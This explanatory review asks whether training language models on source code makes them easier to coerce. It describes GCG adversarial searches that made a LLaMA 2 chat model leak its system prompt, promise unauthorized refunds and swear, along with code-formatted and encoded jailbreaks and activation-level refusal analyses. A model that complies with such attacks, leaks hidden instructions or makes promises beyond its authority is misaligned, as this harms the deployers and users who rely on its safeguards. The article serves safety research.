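# Does training on source code make language models easier to coerce?

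## What does it mean to coerce a language model, and where does code enter its training?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing, most of it from the web, and usually include source code, the text that programmers write to make software. Developers also train the models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a crime, but some users look for wordings that get the help anyway. In 2024 a group of researchers argued that many of the inputs that get past this training work because the model has learned to read code. If so, developers face a trade-off, because code also teaches the model to program and, many of them believe, improves its reasoning.

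### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus of trillions of tokens. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens a little more probable. Grammar, facts, the conventions of legal contracts and the syntax of Python all help with prediction, so the model learns some of each. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as a quiz page would. Ordinary pretraining does not aim to make the model refuse requests.

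Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, has published the whole training sequence for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on high-quality text and on problems in mathematics and code, then a short stage on long documents. The assistant versions then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations that contain good replies. Next, in preference tuning, the model gets pairs of replies to the same request and learns to make the better one more probable. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a scoring program rewards those that pass, for instance by getting a sum right. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the stages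 that produced the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) followed a public recipe that includes safety examples in supervised fine-tuning. These examples come from three datasets, and some are real-world attempts to get around a refusal. The researchers skipped the recipe's reinforcement-learning stages, which add no safety examples. Safety training uses far less data than pretraining. *SmolLM3* (Hugging Face, 2025), the write-up of a small open model, reports 11.2 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 8 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning on all subjects, less than 0.1% of the pretraining amount.

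The training stages are less distinct than their names suggest. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called Soofi S, whose last long stretch of pretraining included examples in the format of supervised fine-tuning, a few of them about safety.

### How much of the corpus is code

The code share of a corpus is the fraction of its tokens that is source code. Olmo 3's corpus has a code share of 6.89 per cent, or 409 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens. Code made up about 1.5 per cent of the 9-trillion-token pool the developers had collected, and they raised its share by including the code roughly three times and cutting the web pages by almost half.

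Other recent models have trained on a larger share of code. Code made up 12 per cent of SmolLM3's training data at first, 15 per cent after 8 trillion tokens and 24 per cent at the end, an average of about 14 per cent. For Soofi S, the share was 14.6 per cent in the main phase and 16.4 per cent in the next. At the low end, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists 6.1 per cent for Marin, an open model from Stanford, and none for C4, an older corpus of cleaned web text.

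These percentages count different things. The Olmo figure covers files from GitHub, the site where programmers share their work. Hugging Face also counts discussions of software bugs and questions from a programmers' forum. Droste and colleagues count web pages that explain code, such as tutorials, and machine-written text about code: reviews, dialogues between a student and a teacher, and translations between programming languages. They list code exercises in conversation form under a separate heading, so Soofi S was trained on more code than its percentage indicates. Droste and colleagues say that most releases disclose little about their data beyond a total token count, which makes it hard to tie the behaviour of any particular commercial model to the amount of code in its corpus.

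Code also appears after pretraining. The Olmo 3 developers used coding problems in midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training a modern model without any code would require changing nearly every stage.

The most obvious reason to train on code is that customers want models that can program. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the products built on that ability. The other reason is the belief that code improves reasoning. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) called this an "anecdotal consensus among practitioners" on which there had been little precise work, and *SmolLM2* (2025) cites better results on reasoning and knowledge tasks as grounds for adding code and mathematics. More code is not always better, though. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), Liu, Bertsch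 and colleagues analysed 92 open models and found a trade-off between language tasks and coding tasks at 15 to 25 per cent code.

### Coercion and jailbreaks

To coerce a language model is to choose an input that makes it do something its developer trained or instructed it not to do. The term comes from *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* by Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), which also made the claim that training on code makes models easier to coerce. They thought research had focused too narrowly on harmful answers and wanted to show what else a hostile input could achieve. They mainly attacked a small LLaMA 2 chat model that Meta had tuned heavily for safety. They used an optimisation program to search for inputs that would make the model give a chosen reply, and most of the inputs it found look like gibberish to a person.

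Some of these inputs made the model swear at the user or state falsehoods as fact. Others were designed to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before every conversation and that a competitor might want to copy. Even after the researchers added an order never to reveal those instructions, one input made the model repeat them 90 per cent of the time, on system prompts not used in the search.

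Attacks could also make the model promise things it had no authority to promise. In one test, it played a car dealership's chatbot and was told that its answers were legally binding and that it must never grant a refund. It agreed to refund a $100,000 Honda Civic in all 50 trials. Other attacks lengthened the model's replies from an average of 128 tokens to 6,019, which increases the cost for whoever pays for the computers.

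Endless output fits the definition a little loosely, since developers seldom write a rule against it, but the model did learn in post-training to finish its replies. "Developer" also has to be read broadly, because in the refund case the instructions come from the dealership that deploys the model rather than from Meta.

A jailbreak is a coercion that aims to get harmful content the model would otherwise refuse to give. *Jailbroken* (2023) defines it more formally, starting with a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ that makes the same request in a different form, and succeeds only if the model gives an on-topic response to P. Most studies of attacks measure jailbreaks. Geiping and colleagues made a claim about coercion in general, so evidence from jailbreaks can confirm or undermine only part of it.

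### Two ways of counting success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge, either a person or another model, decides what counts as harmful. Chang and colleagues use a looser measure, the non-refusal rate, which is the percentage of sampled answers to a prompt that are not refusals. They sample 20 answers to each prompt because a model's answers vary, and a second model labels each answer as a refusal or not.

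The two measures can give different results for the same answers. In an invented example, an attack rewrites four harmful requests, and researchers sample five answers to each. For request B, the model gives advice too vague to help anyone, and for request C, it misunderstands and writes about something else.

| Request | Refusals | Harmless answers | Harmful answers | Non-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
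| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 60% |

The non-refusal rate averages 60 per cent. The attack success rate is 25 per cent, because only request D ever got a harmful answer. If the researchers had taken a single answer per request, the attack success rate would have been 10 per cent on average, because D yields harm in only two tries out of five. A reader can learn little from any of these numbers without knowing how it was measured.

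Request C matters most for the question about code, because a model that has seen hardly any code may not understand a harmful request written as a programming task and may give a useless answer. It would then have an alarmingly high non-refusal rate and a reassuringly low attack success rate, but we could infer little from either about how well its safety training had worked.

Definitions also vary between papers. Geiping and colleagues measured success by how much of a target text appeared in the reply, averaged over 50 samples, so their score of 90 per cent for leaked instructions is not comparable with a 90 per cent score based on judgements of harm. Even refusals are sometimes hard to identify. In Chang and colleagues' study, two authors separately labelled 1,200 answers, and their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

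### Three claims in one question

The question "Does training on code make language models easier to coerce?" combines at least three claims, and there is no reason to assume they are all true or all false.

Claim (a) is that code in pretraining makes a model refuse less, whatever form the request takes. To test this, researchers would have to pretrain models with and without code, give them all the same safety training, and try them on harmful requests in ordinary prose. They would need several models of each kind, because chance alone could make one model with code refuse less than one without it. Chang and colleagues took 25 data recipes (pretraining corpora defined by their sources, filtering and mixing proportions) and did three pretraining runs of each recipe and two rounds of post-training for each run, for a total of 150 models. On jailbreak prompts, the recipe accounted for 49 per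 cent of the variation in how often a model failed to refuse. The particular run accounted for another 32 per cent, although runs of the same recipe differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. Both estimates are rough, and the first could be anywhere from 12 to 70 per cent.

Claim (b) is that code in pretraining opens an extra route, through code and encodings, that safety training does not cover. A model might refuse a request in prose every time and yet answer it when it is restated as a programming task (a code-formatted request) or rewritten in a cipher or machine encoding that the model can read (an encoded request). High success rates for such attacks would show that the route exists, but not that pretraining on code opened it, because nearly all the models tested have seen code, which leaves little basis for comparison. Better evidence would be the gap in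 success rates between prose and code versions of the same requests, measured in models pretrained on different shares of code. A smaller gap in models trained on less code would support the claim, provided that those models still understand the requests. To test whether the route is open because safety training does not cover it, developers can add code-formatted requests to the safety examples and see whether the gap closes.

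Claim (c) is that further training of a finished model on code weakens its refusals. Testing it takes the least compute of the three, because researchers don't have to repeat a pretraining run. They can take a model that has already had safety training, train it on code, and measure its refusals before and after. They also need a control model given the same amount of further training on harmless text without code, because any extra training might weaken refusals. Code-specialised models, which are general models that a developer trained further on large amounts of code, often can't be used to test this claim. If the developer started from a base model and did the safety training after the code training, there were no refusals for the code to weaken, and the case belongs with claim (a).

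## Where did the claim come from, and what did its authors show?

Geiping and five colleagues in Tübingen and Maryland posted their paper in February 2024. They were studying attacks on language models, and code came up only when they looked through the inputs that worked and saw that many resembled fragments of computer programs. So the paper has plenty of evidence about what successful attacks look like, but less about what in a model's training makes them succeed.

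### How the search worked

Geiping and colleagues searched for attacks with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Zou and colleagues had published in 2023, instead of trying different wordings by hand. GCG repeatedly changes the input to make the attacker's chosen reply more probable. It needs the model's parameters to guess which changes will help, so the group worked on open models. Inputs found this way can also work on closed models, but finding ones that do takes much more computing.

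Their usual target was LLaMA 2 7B Chat, which has 7 billion parameters. They gave it a system prompt that Meta had recently withdrawn because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so the model they tested was probably stricter than the one most people used.

In the simplest test, the target reply was a sequence of random numbers. The model had zero probability of producing it without an attack, but produced it in every trial when given an attack input of 256 tokens. The version with 70 billion parameters behaved similarly.

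GCG is not biased toward code, or even toward readable text, as one failed experiment shows. The researchers used it to search for inputs that made a list of standard refusals improbable, hoping the model would then answer. Instead, the inputs it found made the model refuse in Shakespearean English. If a search without a bias toward code keeps returning text that looks like code, the model probably has some weakness to such text, so Geiping and colleagues had good reason to look for an explanation.

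### Reprogramming

They explain this with a strategy they call "(re)programming". A model trained on a lot of code has learned that code and conversation follow different rules. Post-training has taught it to be polite and to refuse certain things in conversation, but in code, what comes next depends on what the program would do. An input that resembles a program can therefore lead the model to continue with the program's output, with little influence from the rules of conversation.

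Swearing is the clearest case. The LLaMA chat models learned to answer even hostile messages politely, but if the input looks like an instruction to print an insult, the insult is the most likely next text. The model predicts the text that would appear if a program ran, without running one. This is what Geiping and colleagues mean when they write that it "simulates" code.

They found reprogramming throughout their examples. Among the inputs that produced swearing, the most common change of style was a switch to programming instructions. Inputs of only 8 or 16 tokens were enough, and several worked every time on LLaMA 2 7B. Others succeeded 43 per cent of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version and 33 per cent of the time on a model called Amber-Safe. The attacks that extracted hidden instructions also contained programming terms connected with repetition, which suit the task of repeating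 text.

Code was only one of several strategies. Some inputs switched between languages, some contained commands to carry out the task, and some invoked imaginary people as if their names carried authority. Others used what the researchers call role hacking, which confuses the model about who wrote which part of the conversation. For example, an input might open a bracket and never close it. The model then continues the text as if it were still the user's turn, closes the bracket, and often goes back to behaving normally.

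The last factor was "glitch tokens", which are vocabulary entries that rarely appear in a model's training data and sometimes cause odd behaviour. They can arise because the vocabulary is fixed before pretraining, and the developer may build it from unrepresentative text. Geiping and colleagues found several in LLaMA 2's vocabulary, including the name of a Java framework. They regard these tokens as a mistake that developers could prevent by checking the vocabulary.

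The researchers counted individual tokens and highlighted examples of each strategy, but they did not sort all their attacks by type, so they did not measure how common each strategy was. Brackets and other punctuation were among the most frequent tokens in the attacks on LLaMA 2 7B. Code-like tokens, as the researchers define them, make up only about one in 18 of those the search could normally choose from, so their prominence is unlikely to be an accident. But brackets are useful for both role hacking and reprogramming, so counting them doesn't show which strategy the attacks used.

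### Searches without code

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Geiping and colleagues restricted the tokens that the search could use to make the model repeat its hidden instructions. Normally, the search could choose from 25,420 tokens made of ASCII characters, roughly those on an English keyboard. One variant excluded all brackets, dots and programming keywords, which left 24,021 tokens. Another allowed only English words. Both variants did worse than the normal search.

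Having fewer tokens to choose from can't explain this. Removing the code-like tokens shrank the set by less than 6 per cent, and a search limited to 1,582 symbol tokens did slightly better than the normal search. The table gives results for individual inputs on this task and two others, all on LLaMA 2 7B. The second is the car dealership's refund, and in the third the input makes the model end the conversation at once.

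| Tokens allowed | Size of set | Repeat hidden instructions | Promise a refund | End the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 69% and 73% | 91% to 100% | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 82% | – | 100% |
| Symbols only | 1,582 | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 63% | – | – |
| Words only | – | worse than ASCII | 100% | 100% |

The searches limited to symbols or to non-Latin text couldn't use English programming keywords, but both could still use the brackets, quotation marks and slashes that are common in code. Their results are therefore weaker evidence against the code explanation than they first appear. The success of the symbol-only search fits reprogramming quite well, but it fits role hacking equally well.

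The refund task gives nearly the opposite result. Symbols alone worked only 10 per cent of the time, while words alone worked every time. This doesn't show that code is unnecessary for the task, because the successful words included several programming terms. Restricting the text to words had removed the punctuation of code but left some of its vocabulary.

The Chinese result is the better counterexample because it shows that an input doesn't have to look like code to control the model. The input contained no brackets or programming keywords, but it still extracted 63 per cent of the hidden text on average, not far below the 69 and 73 per cent for ASCII. In a separate experiment, Chinese characters alone made the model return a chosen web address every time.

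The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight, because most of the percentages describe a single input and Geiping and colleagues warn of considerable noise from the random element in the search. Another run might easily have reversed the order of 73 and 80 per cent. The experiment does support the claim that code-like tokens make extraction easier for this algorithm on this model. The researchers write that the strategies describe the attacks they found, but that "we see no evidence that they are necessary". They also write that extraction without code tokens is harder but "by no means impossible".

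### From simulating code to blaming pretraining

The paper exists in two versions, and their abstracts make different claims. In the preprint, Geiping and colleagues write that many attacks "stem from the practice of pre-training LLMs with coding capabilities", and they also name glitch tokens as a source. In the version for a workshop at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, they still mention glitch tokens, but on code they say only that attacks tend to control the model "by coercing it to simulate code".

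The workshop wording describes what happens when an attack works, while the preprint's wording points to a cause in training and suggests that a model trained without code would have fewer weaknesses. The rest of the preprint doesn't quite make this much bigger claim. In the conclusion, the authors describe the simulation of code as the broadest mechanism they found. They point out that web data contains a lot of code mixed with ordinary language, and that developers want models to handle both because people use them as coding assistants. They conclude that this dependence "appears hard to resolve".

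The argument is roughly that the search finds inputs that resemble code, and that these inputs work because the model continues them as code, which it can do because it saw code in pretraining. The conclusion is that pretraining on code is responsible for the attacks.

The first step is an observation, and the second is a plausible reading of many examples. The third is hard to dispute, since a model that had never seen code could hardly imitate it. The last step is the problem. Even if a particular input works only because the model knows code, a model without that knowledge might be just as easy to coerce in some other way, since the search could still use foreign languages, open brackets and imaginary authorities.

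To find out whether training on code makes models easier to coerce, researchers would have to run the same search on models pretrained with and without code. Every model Geiping and colleagues attacked had been trained on code, and their restricted searches removed code only from the attack, not from the training data. They also don't know how much code their main target was trained on. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues don't say what share of the training corpus was code. They report that 8.38 per cent of the corpus was in no language they could identify, and that this portion includes code. Models pretrained on different data recipes, such as those Chang and colleagues studied, are better suited to the comparison.

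Leaving code out of the training data is also unlikely to end adversarial attacks, for two general reasons. Geiping and colleagues describe these attacks as something that "emerges in all modern neural networks", and researchers found them in image classifiers, which don't read code, a decade before this paper. Geiping and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof by Wolf and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, if a language model has any chance of showing some behaviour, a long enough prompt exists that will bring it about. Neither point rules out that code makes the attacker's job easier.

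### What later studies of the same search found

The original paper lacks a baseline for how much code to expect in an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* (2024), which Geiping co-wrote, comes closer to providing one. It traces pairs of neighbouring tokens from optimised attacks to the kinds of text where they occur. For most models, the attacks relied on pairs from code, which supports the original observation and extends it to more models. Oddly, though, one attack on LLaMA 2 7B, the model that started the discussion, used proportionally less code than the reference corpus contains.

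*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) explains the success of these inputs without mentioning code. The researchers used GCG to generate 1,200 strings against Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and attached them to harmful requests. They found that the attacks depended on attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and specifically on the path from the string to the formatting markers just before the model's reply. Blocking this path consistently made the attacks fail, and copying the activity at those markers from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

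The strings had over 1.5 times as much influence at that point as other added text, including a jailbreak written by hand, and the harmful request had very little. Strings that worked on many different requests had the strongest effect. On this account, an input succeeds by outweighing the request, whatever the input looks like. The two explanations are compatible, because text that resembles code might be especially good at outweighing a request. Still, a string full of brackets might work for reasons that have little to do with the model acting out a program, and we can't tell which explanation is right by reading the string.

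Results on newer models are mixed. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of the algorithm on three models with between half a billion and 20 billion parameters. The attack succeeded less often on larger models. Coding prompts were much more vulnerable than the usual harmful requests, which the researchers took as a sign that attackers can exploit reasoning. This difference doesn't establish that training on code makes models easier to coerce, because the two sets of prompts ask for different things and safety training concentrates on harmful requests. The comparison also doesn't account for the models' training data.

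The same study found that checking only how a reply begins greatly overstates success, compared with having GPT-4o judge the reply's meaning. Geiping and colleagues had encountered this problem in one attempted jailbreak, where LLaMA 2 7B agreed to help build a bomb and then produced what they thought might be a cake recipe.

### One old model

Nearly all the detailed evidence in the original paper comes from a single model that is now more than three years old. The other models the group attacked, such as Vicuna and Zephyr, date from the same period. Findings about attacks may not carry over even between models of the same generation. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates and found that the best template for a model was still the best after a new pretraining run in only 27 per cent of pairs. Their templates are a different kind of attack from GCG's strings, but the result is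 a reason for caution about generalizing from one model's weaknesses.

LLaMA 2 7B was also poor at programming. Touvron and colleagues report that its base model solved 16.8 per cent of the problems on two standard coding tests. It therefore didn't need to understand programs well to "simulate" code. A model may need only a rough sense of what code looks like for this kind of attack to work, in which case a small amount of code in the corpus could be enough. Newer models know far more about code, but many have also had more safety training, so we can't tell from the age of the evidence whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

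The safety training is another possible cause. Touvron and colleagues asked people to write prompts that might provoke bad answers, and used those prompts to teach the model to respond safely. They say the writers tried psychological manipulation, false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play, languages other than English "and others", but they don't mention code. If the writers rarely used code, the model may have been able to read harmful requests written in it without having learned to refuse them, which researchers call mismatched generalization.

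## Why might a model do in code what it refuses in prose?

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. *Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei and two colleagues at Berkeley, introduced the term to explain why GPT-4 and an early Claude model answered requests they should have refused. Its examples included encodings such as Base64 and requests for answers in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

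In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) added code-formatted requests like those in their attack to the safety training of a Llama model. The attack's success rate fell from 90 to 62 per cent, but most requests still got through. The training may have been too light, or something besides a lack of such examples may make the model comply.

A similar gap appears when the request is in prose and the answer would be a program. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets, cites its authors' unpublished comparison of thirteen code-specialised models. The models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful, such as how software can secretly record what a person types, but refused fewer of the matched requests to write the software. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. All thirteen models had trained heavily on code, so such training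 doesn't seem to make a large gap inevitable.

Wei and his colleagues proposed a second explanation, competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In one test, GPT-4 gave harmful answers when instructed to open its reply in an agreeable tone, but not when instructed to open with a plain greeting.

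Competing objectives can operate without any code, so they can't by themselves explain why models respond differently to code and prose. They may still explain part of the success of code attacks, because a request to finish a program looks like an ordinary instruction, and developers train models not to refuse those. On GPT-4o, Liang and colleagues' attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time with its full set of accompanying instructions but only 36 per cent of the time with the code alone, so more than half of its success on that model depended on those instructions.

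Wei and his colleagues designed attacks around their two ideas, and the attacks worked on over 96 per cent of the requests they tried. That makes the ideas good guides to a model's weaknesses, but an attack can work for a reason its designer didn't have in mind.

### The habit of finishing

*Jailbroken* also provides the starting point for a third explanation. In ordinary text, a reply that has begun rarely turns into a refusal, so pretraining favours carrying on. Training on code might strengthen this tendency, because in a software repository the name and description of a function are nearly always followed by instructions that do what the description says. Programmers leave functions empty and write error messages, but they seldom stop halfway to decline on moral grounds. "Reprogramming", Geiping and colleagues' term for inputs that lead a model to continue with a program's output, is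 a closely related idea.

If this account is right, a model should find it harder to refuse an unfinished program than a finished one with the same content, and a model pretrained on more code should be more reluctant to stop partway. Both predictions are reasonable, but the evidence for the habit of continuing comes from attacks in prose, such as the agreeable opening that worked on GPT-4, so it is only a guess that code strengthens the habit.

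### The habit of structured output

There is better evidence that code affects how a model begins its reply. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) compared two small Spanish-language cybersecurity models trained to make tool calls. A tool call is a short structured message that another program can carry out, such as a request to search a database.

The two models share a basic design and a vocabulary, but their training data differed greatly. The smaller model has 662 million parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens, of which only about 10 million showed conversations or tool calls. Code and technical text made up about 65 per cent of its training data. By comparison, code made up about 7 per cent of Olmo 3's. The larger model has 1.1 billion parameters and trained mainly on web pages and educational text, then went through a further stage of about 6 billion tokens,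 nearly a third of them devoted to tool use.

Santillana tested both models on 269 examples from their tool-use training data. The code-heavy model wrote a well-formed tool call for 93 per cent of them and the web-heavy model for 10 per cent, even though the web-heavy model had seen far more such examples.

The code-heavy model also made tool calls when it shouldn't have. On 48 general questions that needed no tool, it answered without one only 35 per cent of the time. On 23 questions that mentioned something like a software flaw or a command but asked only for an explanation, it did so 9 per cent of the time. Very early in training, after about 65 million tokens, the model already gave the marker that opens a tool call an average probability of 0.86 where a call was expected. One test example told the model not to use a tool, but it made a call anyway at all 15 stages of training that Santillana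 checked.

Santillana's explanation is that brackets, colons and quotation marks are common in code and rare in prose, so a model trained mostly on code treats structured output as likely whether or not the question calls for it. The web-heavy model's history fits this. At the earliest saved point in its training, it gave the opening marker a probability of 0.43. After another 3 billion tokens or so, of which 90 per cent were prose and 5 per cent code, the probability had fallen below one in a million. The lost ability was probably memorisation, though, since every call the model could still make at that earliest point was an exact copy of a training example.

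A refusal is usually a sentence of prose. If a model is very likely to start its response with an opening bracket, it may begin that way instead of refusing, before the content of the request has had much effect. We would then expect models to refuse harmful requests less often when the requests ask for structured output, with the largest drop in models with the most code in their training.

Santillana didn't test harmful requests, so this is an extrapolation. The two models also differ in size, amount of training and the order of their training data, any of which might matter. Other training can also produce the habit. After a short round of further training on tool calls and other material, the web-heavy model called tools reliably, and it too answered only 17 per cent of the explanation questions without calling one.

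### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for the cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, which we can treat as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. To find a direction connected with refusal, researchers average the activations over many harmful prompts, average them over many harmless ones, and take the difference:

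v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is an average, and the division scales the result to length 1. For a new prompt with activation h, the dot product h · v measures how far the activation points in that direction.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that this refusal direction affects behaviour. Removing it from the activations made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

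Refusing a request is different from recognising that it is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness in models' activations that is distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request.

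Code could therefore keep a model from registering harm, or keep it from refusing after it has registered the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these two failures, which need different remedies. If the model doesn't register the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it registers the harm but doesn't refuse, developers have to repair the connection between recognition and refusal. The study tried to determine which was happening by measuring activations, but withdrew that analysis because its instrument wasn't reliable enough.

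### What the activations show when the request is code

Liang and colleagues recorded Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of 50 code-formatted harmful requests that the model had answered, 50 that it had refused, and 50 samples of harmless code. In the early layers, the three groups overlapped. From layer 16, about halfway through the model, the refused requests formed a separate cluster, while the answered ones stayed close to the harmless code.

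They then calculated a refusal direction from the difference between the refused requests and the harmless code. The successful requests scored about as low on it as the harmless code did, at every layer they examined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The direction was built to separate the refused requests from the harmless code, so those two groups were bound to differ on it. The researchers had also picked the successful requests because the model didn't refuse them, so the low scores partly reflect that selection.

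In their steering experiment, Liang and colleagues took the direction that separates refused from successful requests and added it to the model's activations while it processed requests it had previously answered. The model began to refuse them, and did so more often as the steering got stronger. The effect was greatest near layer 16. Steering had nearly the opposite effect on requests the model had refused, and the model completed the code with harmful content. So the model can refuse the requests it answers, but the activity that would produce a refusal is missing.

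The 50 refused requests were also harmful and written as code, yet they produced a strong refusal signal. So code format alone doesn't switch off refusal in this model, and its safety training works on some requests written as code.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for harmfulness and refusal from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. None of these requests came from the attacks, so the researchers avoided building the directions from the same inputs they wanted to explain. They then measured three kinds of successful attack against both directions. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

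| Input | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | strong | strong | strong |
| Role play | present | suppressed | strong |
| Reworded in prose | lower than for harmless requests | present | strong |
| Written as code | near harmless requests | near harmless requests | weaker, but above harmless |
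| Harmless request | absent | absent | absent |

Role play triggered the model's harm signal but not its refusal signal. Code triggered neither, and Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a similar result. This favours the view that code hides the harm from the model. But the researchers derived their directions from ordinary requests, and these might miss a different representation of harm in code.

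The last column shows that the models partly recognised harmful content as they produced it. They continued anyway, as we would expect if they had a habit of finishing what they start. However, the recognition was stronger for role play and reworded prose, and the models continued there too. Language models seem generally reluctant to stop partway, whether or not code adds to that reluctance.

Models don't handle all unfamiliar inputs the way they handle code. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that in human languages with little training data, a model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the model refuses harmful ones far less often. "Mismatched generalization" therefore covers at least two internal failures, and a remedy for one language or format may not work for another.

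It also assumes that a model either can or can't read an input, which is too simple. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open models on harmful requests written in unusual characters, such as Arabic in Latin letters. The average refusal rate for the Arabic requests fell from 93 to 25 per cent, yet the models could often still identify what the requests meant. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning from four similar options 78.5 per cent of the time, but refused only 5 per cent of the same requests.

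When models stopped refusing, they mostly didn't give harmful answers. On average, 64 per cent of replies to the rewritten Arabic were off-topic, and only 1 per cent of the study's 12,000 replies contained specific harmful content. When Bin Safi had models decode a request first and then answer it, refusals rose in 11 of 15 comparisons. Evidently a model can have an ability without using it in an ordinary reply. None of these inputs was code. Successful code attacks do produce usable answers, so models must make more use of a request's meaning in those cases than they did here.

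One possible reason for the missing signal is that refusal depends on only a small part of what a model understands. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. The model's representation of moral content formed in pretraining and largely survived post-training. Its refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the nearest equivalent in the base model, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one.

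Reblitz-Richardson tested what refusal depends on by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the moral representation increased the influence on the model's moral judgements to 66 per cent of the full effect, but the influence on refusal levelled off at about 24 per cent, roughly what a single harm direction could account for. If refusal relies on such a narrow cue, a harmful request written in code could lack it.

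This result is tentative, comes from a small sample, and doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on moral content about as broadly as judgement did. Chua and colleagues found no harm signal for code in that same model, so a narrow cue can't be the whole explanation. Even a refusal mechanism that draws broadly on moral content can't work if a request in code never activates that content.

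### Does code training create the gap, or only the ability?

These mechanisms support two readings of the claim that training on code makes models easier to coerce. The first is that training on code itself makes refusals less likely. The second is that it teaches the model to understand requests in code, but developers then do too little safety training on those requests. The model therefore refuses them less often than requests in prose.

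The habits of finishing and of structured output fit the view that code training creates the gap. If these habits are responsible, the gap should keep growing with the share of code in training, even among models that read code equally well, and some of it should remain after thorough safety training on code. Mismatched generalization fits the view that code training only gives a model the ability to understand code. If it is responsible, the gap should appear once the model can understand a request in code, and more code after that should matter little. Competing objectives don't support one view over the other, because they also apply in prose.

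The missing internal signal is harder to explain. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that refusal comes mostly from post-training suggests that what a model refuses depends on its safety examples, so the signal may be missing because those examples neglected code. But pretraining might also teach a model to represent code mainly by what it computes and hardly at all by what it could do to people. Safety training would then have less to build on, and code training would be partly responsible.

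The evidence currently favors neglect of code in safety training over a habit learned from code. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused some harmful requests in code, and a modest push on its activations made it refuse others. Safety examples written in code lowered the success rate of one attack by 28 points. The evidence for a learned habit comes mainly from one pair of small models and a task unrelated to harm.

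The two readings also differ on ordinary prose. Neglected safety training on code gives no reason to expect a model trained on more code to refuse fewer harmful requests in plain English, but a general inclination to complete whatever it is given could have that effect.

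## How often do requests written as code succeed, and has that changed?

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) restated 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, as programming tasks and sent them to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They tried each request once and used three formats, each less like prose than the one before. The average attack success rate rose from 51 to 68 to 78 per cent across the three formats. They also sent 50 of the requests in plain prose to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and neither model gave a harmful answer.

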